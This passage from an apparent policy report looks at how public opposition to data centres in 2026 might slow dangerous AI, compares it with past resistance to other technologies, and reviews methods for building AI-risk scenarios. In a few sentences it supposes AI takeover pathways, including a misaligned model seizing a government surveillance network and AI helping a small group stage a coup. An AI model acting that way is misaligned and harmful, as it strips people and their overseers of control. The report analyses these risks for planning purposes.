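Opponents of data centres are better organised. *Q1 2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. For the next three months, Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites the firm Relae, which counted 16 cancellations worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16, and the developers withdrew the other five. Relae counted only cancellations, so its lower total doesn't mean that opposition weakened.

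On 3 November 2026, voters also favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which included five full bans and twelve partial ones, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Brown's win doesn't prove that data centres decided the race.

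In July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centers. It covers sites that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026) and will last up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

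Opponents have held back far less computing power than this suggests. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, a project-by-project check by the research firm SemiAnalysis found that more than 300 local moratoriums would probably delay only three projects. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, and the firm expects 38 gigawatts to open across the country in 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most of the other projects already had legal protection or wouldn't need the blocked permit until after the moratorium ended. The $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted in the first half of 2026 is also only about 2% of the $10 trillion in Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026).

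Data centres due in 2028 are more exposed. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, and developers haven't started building most of it. Nearly 30% of it is in Texas, where the state stopped issuing environmental permits for data centres on 21 September, in addition to an audit of requests to join the grid. Barkin and colleagues calculate that the interruption would be short if permits resume in December, but could last almost a year if the state waits for new laws.

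If every Texas project due in 2028 slipped into 2029, the United States would lose about 30% of its new capacity for 2028. In the frozen bond market example above, computing power still roughly doubled within a year after a cut of the same proportion in worldwide chip purchases. The Texas delay would probably cause a smaller loss, since companies could install some of the chips elsewhere. They could also protect their research by serving fewer customers.

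Most of this opposition isn't about losing control of AI. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the grid among voters' concerns. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. Developers have started to offer credits towards household bills, which may win over people who object to the cost but wouldn't reassure anyone who fears extinction.

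### Strikes, a lawsuit and three bills

Unions have slowed particular uses of AI and automation. In 2025, American video game performers ended a nearly year-long strike with a contract that requires their consent before a company makes a digital replica of them. That year, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that keeps a ban on full automation in their ports. These contracts protect jobs in two industries, but they don't limit which models AI companies can train. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, neither of which seems to have delayed a model.

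The most direct attempt to stop development is a lawsuit. Nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the danger. The suit had not stopped any development by early December.

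Congress hasn't slowed anything either. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but this might not affect models it uses only for its own research. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, well after the takeover in *AI 2027*.

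### When opposition makes things worse

Moratoriums, licences and refusals to use AI are brakes. Whether opposition acts as a brake depends partly on whether people accept their government. People who distrust AI but accept the government can ask for a law and expect companies to obey it. People who reject both are more likely to turn to sabotage or riots, which could act as accelerants.

A government might respond to weekly blockades of its data centres with repression, using AI to identify the organisers. The system would need access to cameras, phones and police records, and its use would make the next protest harder to organise. People in a gradual pathway would lose influence just when they were trying to defend it, while a misaligned model could take control of the surveillance network in a fast pathway.

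A president could use emergency powers to declare data centres vital to national security and override local bans. The same order might exempt the sites from outside inspection. Opponents could then no longer block the data centres, and nobody outside the project could check the models.

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could help a small group seize power in a coup. Their argument is especially strong for a government that few people would defend.

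A company that expects protests after each release might keep its best models to itself, or build its data centres in a country where residents have no vote on the matter. So far, though, opposition has made data-centre projects a little more open. Barkin and colleagues report that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept residents uninformed. Relocation would not always avoid resistance. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that governments in many parts of the world have imposed moratoriums.

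There is better evidence that public opposition could slow these pathways than that it could speed them up, a claim that rests mainly on arguments about incentives. American opponents still mostly use elections and planning meetings, even though 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. It would be harder for opponents to keep relying on these channels if governments repeatedly overruled the results.

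### Technologies that people have resisted before

Opponents slowed nuclear power in several countries, though France kept building reactors. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against opening a reactor that was already complete, and it never produced electricity. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in 1979, and the American regulator approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Public fear was only part of the reason. Power companies there had begun cancelling orders before the accident because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

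Genetically modified (GM) crops met similar resistance in Europe without any comparable accident. An unrelated scandal over "mad cow disease" had damaged trust in food regulators, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 to 2004, and its farmers still grow very little GM food. But the opposition did not stop the technology's development. American farmers adopted the crops widely, and European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya.

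The Luddites failed, but the English farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians whom Jedlička cites on both revolts, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale and that Swing was therefore far more effective than the other machine-breaking movements. Farm labour was cheap, so farmers lost little by threshing by hand. Textile manufacturers had more to lose from giving up their machines, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to protect them.

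Public opposition to nuclear weapons changed how governments tested them but didn't make the main powers give them up. Alarm about radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but all three continued to test underground.

| Technology | Did opposition slow it? | Visible accident | Substitute | Military value | Concentrated sites |
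|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, in some countries | Yes | Coal and gas | Limited | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | Yes | No | Conventional crops | None | No |
| Threshing machines | Yes, in parts of England | No | Cheap farm labour | None | No |
| Textile machines | Hardly | No | Hand work, at a higher cost | Little | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons | Only some tests | Yes, fallout | None that governments accepted | Very high | Yes |
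| AI | A little so far | None on this scale | Human work, at a rising relative cost | High | Data centres, but not copies of models |

The three technologies that public opposition clearly slowed each had an affordable substitute and little or no military value. Accidents and concentrated sites helped the opponents of nuclear power, but the other two movements succeeded without either. Although five selected cases can't establish a rule, they suggest that a frightening AI accident might not be enough by itself to slow AI, because governments would still want its military advantages and companies would still want cheaper labour.

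The comparison is more encouraging for particular uses of AI. A hospital can go back to human receptionists, much as a farmer could go back to threshing by hand, as long as people still know how to do the job. An army has no such substitute if it believes its enemy has faster AI.

### Can opinion matter in time?

A sceptic could accept the poll results but expect them to make no difference, because opposition to AI, though broad, may be a low priority for most voters. In the Politico poll, 29% chose higher electricity costs as their main concern, compared with 21% who chose job losses. Voters who care most about their bills may lose interest once someone else pays for the grid.

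Voters also can't oppose decisions they don't know about. A data centre needs land, water and permits, so a town council has a say in it, but an AI company can give a new model control of its research without asking the council or telling anyone outside the company. That step matters most in a fast takeover. By the time the public learns of the danger from an accident, the system may already be too capable to stop.

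Governments may put national security ahead of public opposition, even when voters are well informed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that leaders of AI companies have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but that President Trump has resisted one because China might gain an advantage. GO-Science expects commercial and national security pressures to drive rapid, extensive adoption of AI in most of its future scenarios.

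All three objections have some force, but none rules out an effect. Opponents can delay an AI takeover without caring about that risk, because blocking a data centre over electricity bills reduces the supply of computing power just as much as blocking it for fear of extinction. Priorities can also change quickly. Davis and Olson report that local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025.

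Public opinion can also affect what happens inside a company, but only through institutions. Employees can refuse to work on a project or report it, and lawmakers can require companies to give inspectors access, as the SAFE AI Act attempts to do. If such a bill were ready when an accident happened, Congress could pass it much faster than if it had to start from nothing. The accident would have to be serious enough to alarm people but small enough to leave them in control.

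The security argument hasn't prevented every restriction either. Texas froze its permits under a Republican governor, while a Republican president opposed slowing AI down. Barkin and colleagues examined 20 candidates for governor. Nine wanted a pause on new data centres and eleven wanted conditions, with the parties split about evenly. The test-ban treaty is a more modest precedent, because it limited a military technology only after the rival powers had agreed to the same limit.

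The sceptic is probably right about a takeover by early 2028. Candidates elected in November 2026 take office in 2027, when the data centres they campaigned against will be opening. Companies are still building and employers are still adopting AI, so nothing in 2026 suggests that opposition has weakened the incentives to build dangerous AI as much as the worked example based on Carlsmith's premises assumed. If the takeover came around 2030, there would be more time, and a long freeze in several large states could delay some training runs.

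Opposition could do more against gradual disempowerment, because employers, schools, courts and ministries would have to adopt AI where people can see it and object. A rule that keeps a human in charge of benefits or prison sentences can help even if AI research continues. But such protections may not last. The dockworkers' contract runs until 2030, and if the ports need fewer dockworkers by then, their threat to strike will be weaker in the next negotiation.

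## Can scenarios include more driving forces and stay usable?

Scenario writers can include more driving forces and keep their work usable if they discard most of the combinations before they write any stories. If they already have a detailed technical story, it usually takes less work to change one neglected driving force at a time and see how the ending changes.

### From 32 futures to 512

Every extra factor with two possible outcomes doubles the number of futures. For its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science gave each of five critical uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Officials removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Adding energy, public finance, population and legitimacy would make nine factors and 2⁹ = 512 combinations. If officials kept the same share, the experts would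 have to choose from 208.

Nine factors are still manageable. CFG turned its nine core factors into yes-or-no questions and reduced the 512 combinations to ten narratives. It also cites the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of social scenarios from climate research, as a reminder to place AI within wider patterns of inequality and governance. CFG had room for public finance and population among the nine but chose other factors.

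### Removing what cannot coexist

Both teams used general morphological analysis, which works by comparing two factors at a time:

1. Choose the factors and give each a few possible states.
2. List every combination of states.
3. Take the states in pairs and mark each pair that could not occur together.
4. Delete every combination that contains a marked pair.
5. Group the similar ones that remain and choose which to write up.

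The method copes with extra factors because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. For n factors with two states each,

combinations = 2ⁿ

pairs of states to check = 2n(n − 1)

Going from five factors to nine multiplies the number of combinations by 16, but the number of pairs of factor values only rises from 40 to 144. Ruling out a pair also removes a quarter of all the combinations. For example, CFG eliminated 128 of its 512 combinations by ruling out an arms race without automated AI research.

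A small invented example has three factors: automation is fast or slow, public finances are sound or strained, and protests over jobs lost to AI are large or small. These give eight combinations and 12 pairs of states. An analyst might decide that large protests can't happen if automation is slow, because employers would have replaced hardly anyone. Excluding that pair removes two combinations and leaves six.

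Analysts can also delete combinations for reasons other than consistency. CFG left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That is a sensible choice for planning, but it means that the share of bad endings in the final set does not indicate how likely a bad ending is.

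### Scoring how factors push each other

Morphological analysis treats two states as either compatible or not. Cross-impact balance analysis also considers how strongly each factor pushes the others. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, set out the procedure. Experts score every push from −3 to +3, and then

score of a state = sum of the pushes it receives from the current states of all the other factors

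A combination is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed. The table gives invented scores for the three factors above. Each number measures the push towards the state at the head of the column, and the opposite state gets the same number with the sign reversed.

| Current state | Fast automation | Strained finances | Large protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automation | – | +1 | +2 |
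| Slow automation | – | −1 | −2 |
| Strained finances | +2 | – | +1 |
| Sound finances | −2 | – | −1 |
| Large protests | −1 | 0 | – |
| Small protests | +1 | 0 | – |

Suppose automation is fast, finances are strained and protests are large. Strained finances push automation towards "fast" by 2 and large protests push it towards "slow" by 1, so "fast" scores +1 and "slow" scores −1. Strained finances score +1 and large protests score +3. Each of these states scores higher than its alternative, so the combination is consistent. The only other consistent combination is slow automation, sound finances and small protests.

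One of the six rejected combinations has slow automation, strained finances and small protests. It fails because strained finances and small protests push automation towards "fast" by 3. Yet it fairly describes several rich countries in 2026. The method finds states a society could settle into, and it can discard the unstable periods in between, when a catastrophe may be most likely. Ross and Ross acknowledge a related limit, that the method does not explicitly model a sudden break from one regime to another.

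Changing a single score can also change the result. If large protests push automation away from "fast" by 3 instead of 1, the dangerous combination is no longer consistent, leaving only the calm one. To test for this, Ross and Ross have the experts state their confidence in each score, vary the scores at random over many runs, and count how often a combination stays consistent.

Ross and Ross's study has 15 factors with three states each, which gives about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. Few human panels would have time to assign that many, so one language model plays five experts who must argue before they agree. Anyone can check the reasoning behind a score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. But five characters played by the same model probably share its blind spots, and their disagreements are weaker evidence than disagreements between people.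 Using several different models, which Ross and Ross suggest as an option, would help a little. The study is about Germany's energy transition, and nobody appears to have applied the method to an AI catastrophe.

### How climate research shares its assumptions

Climate researchers had the same problem on a larger scale, since emissions depend on population, income, technology and politics over a century. They agreed on five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), published in 2017: sustainability, middle of the road, regional rivalry, inequality, and fossil-fuelled development. Each combines a narrative about matters such as governance and inequality with figures for population, income, education and urbanisation in every country. Modellers can therefore choose from five sets of assumptions instead of thousands of possible combinations.

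The SSPs deliberately leave out climate damage and climate policy. Researchers add those by combining a social pathway with a level of warming, and can then see which matters more. In one set of projections, global exposure to several climate risks at once roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure was 8 to 32 times as high under the regional rivalry pathway as under the sustainability pathway. Without shared social assumptions, it would be much harder to tell whether two studies' results differed because of their assumptions about the climate or about society.

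By the end of 2019, researchers had used the SSPs in more than 1,370 analyses, so the SSPs' faults affected a lot of research. The starting figures date from 2010, and wars, political upheavals and other shocks are probably under-represented. Many studies paired a society with a level of warming that it could not produce in models. Although the SSPs were built around society, they left out much of what decides whether people accept a policy. *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* finds that the storylines pay too little attention to participation, accountability and justice. In *Climate Futures are Political Futures*, Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues propose adding political development.

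AI is another gap in the SSPs. Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024), in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, argue that it could affect every driver and soon make today's scenarios obsolete. Some researchers have begun to fill these gaps. Fan, Wilson and colleagues, in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, used historical evidence from 62 countries to project the spread of digital technology in each pathway, and *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* extends this approach to data centres.

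The closest proposals for an AI counterpart are also about emissions. Koomey (2024), in *Our Nature commentary on AI scenarios, out today*, summarises a call for a standard set of AI-driven emission scenarios. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* sets out a framework combining the growth of AI with climate policy and AI policy. In its examples, total carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 range from 11% above a baseline without AI effects to 1.4% below it.

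Nobody appears to have proposed a common set of social assumptions for research on AI catastrophe. GO-Science hopes its scenarios will become a "shared baseline" across the British government, but each scenario already includes a particular course of AI progress, so another researcher can't easily combine its social assumptions with a different one. If the two were kept separate, five sets of social assumptions and three courses of AI progress would make only 15 combinations.

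The separation would be harder to maintain than in climate research, because AI could transform incomes and politics within a few years of the scenario's start. An AI version might therefore fix only the starting conditions and the forces that begin outside AI, such as public debt, the age structure, spare grid capacity and trust in government, and let scenario authors work out the rest.

### Generating the events as well

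Morphological analysis and the basic form of cross-impact balance both produce a combination of states, but not the events that lead to it. A program described in *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) generates the sequences of events. An analyst lists the actors, what each of them wants, which events can happen, and what each event requires and changes. The program then searches for chains of events from a fixed starting date and returns one chain for each different outcome it can reach. It rejects chains in which an actor does something for no reason, or in which nothing the analyst cares about has changed by the end.

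One test of Polyscene started on 1 January 2021 with six countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. They form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With at most five events per chain, Polyscene took about eight seconds to find eight outcomes, which involved wars between five of the pairs. Three of those five pairs, and no others among the 15, had fought by the start of 2026. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time. But anyone who followed the news in 2021 would have done much better than random, and Abdelwahed and colleagues already knew about the wars when they ran the test.

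A test on shipping through the Suez Canal was less successful. The program included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea but missed the factory closures that followed in January 2024. A chain was limited to five events, and a factory could close only after six: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the manufacturer's stock of parts. For the Panama Canal, the program included a diversion but attributed it to a blockage, when the real cause was a drought.

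Both errors would matter for AI scenarios. A scenario limited to five events could include a stolen model and a cyberattack, but probably not the long sequence by which an ageing workforce makes a country dependent on AI. A scenario that reaches an outcome through the wrong cause would mislead a government about what to prevent. Raising the limit helps (a limit of seven events produced 11 outcomes in the war example), but the program cannot include an event that the analyst did not write down.

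### What a government must be able to do

A government may not need to read hundreds of scenarios if it can identify the abilities that are useful in most of them. Capability-based planning, long used in defence, starts by looking for those abilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 28 scenarios in four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, it varies three conditions that each have two possible values, such as whether someone intended the harm and whether AI had begun to improve itself. It then rates whether a government would need a given ability, could improvise it in time, or could use something else instead.

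The number of irreplaceable abilities varied about as much within a threat class as between classes. A government may therefore learn less about what it needs from knowing that a crisis is a "loss of control" than from knowing the conditions in which it happens. This result concerns the response, not how many people die or whether humanity recovers. It is provisional because the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice. None of the conditions concerns energy, public finance or population, so the study can't show whether those would matter as much.

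Mengesha and colleagues found that the priorities of mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. If that holds for the full list, a government could start on them before anyone agrees which future is likely.

The choice of scenarios still matters. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. Adding the four neglected drivers as further conditions would avoid one such bias, but it would raise the number of scenarios to 128 in each class and 512 in all. Rating 65 abilities against each scenario would take 33,280 assessments, and Mengesha and colleagues already describe expert time as the bottleneck.

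### One driver at a time

The main objection to adding more factors is that a table with nine of them looks complete. It still leaves out religion, crime, disease and everything nobody thought of, and its neat columns may hide how many of the scores are guesses. These problems don't justify a short list, though. In the fault-tree experiments, people underestimated the causes they could not see, so listing a driver at least gets it some attention.

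In a one-driver stress test, the author makes a smaller claim. They keep the technical story, change one neglected driver, and follow the consequences step by step. The two versions of the invented story about the AI company were such a test, with a fiscal crisis as the driver.

Published pathways are a good place to start. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* says that research often neglects second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow mass unemployment. The paper also reduces one kind of attack to three stages: a model has dangerous knowledge of weapons, someone releases a weapon, and many people are hurt or die. The table below applies four invented stress tests to these stages, with a biological weapon as the example.

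| Driver changed | Dangerous model | Release | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity shortage | Arrives later | Little change | Little change |
| Strained public finances | Little change | Less screening of DNA orders | Fewer hospital beds, slower vaccines |
| Older population | Little change | Little change | More deaths if the disease mainly kills old people |
| Government loses legitimacy | Little change | Little change | More people ignore quarantine |

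Three of the four drivers act on the last stage, which a test of the model's knowledge would not cover. An author who found this could spend the next month on hospitals and quarantine instead of adding detail about the model.

Testing four drivers one at a time requires five versions of the story, including the original, while testing every combination would require 16. But testing them one at a time ignores interactions, which can produce the wrong answer. Suppose a story has a 10% risk of catastrophe. An electricity shortage alone lowers it to 8%, because it gives inspectors an extra year to find the model's flaw. A fiscal crisis alone raises it to 11%, because the government dismisses the inspectors. Adding both changes to the original 10% gives 9%. But if both happen, no inspectors are left to use the extra year, and the risk could be 11%.

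Also testing the pairs would add six versions, bringing the total to 11. An author can save time by pairing only the drivers that changed the story on their own, but may miss two drivers that matter only in combination.

A mixed set of scenarios covers more interactions with fewer stories. Six stories can include every pair of states among nine factors that have two possible states each. Software testers use the same mathematical result to check combinations of settings. However, the stories differ in several ways at once, so a reader can't tell which factor changed the ending. That is acceptable to a ministry that only wants to know whether its plans would survive unfamiliar conditions, but a forecaster who wants to know how much a fiscal crisis adds to the risk needs two stories that differ only in whether the crisis happens.
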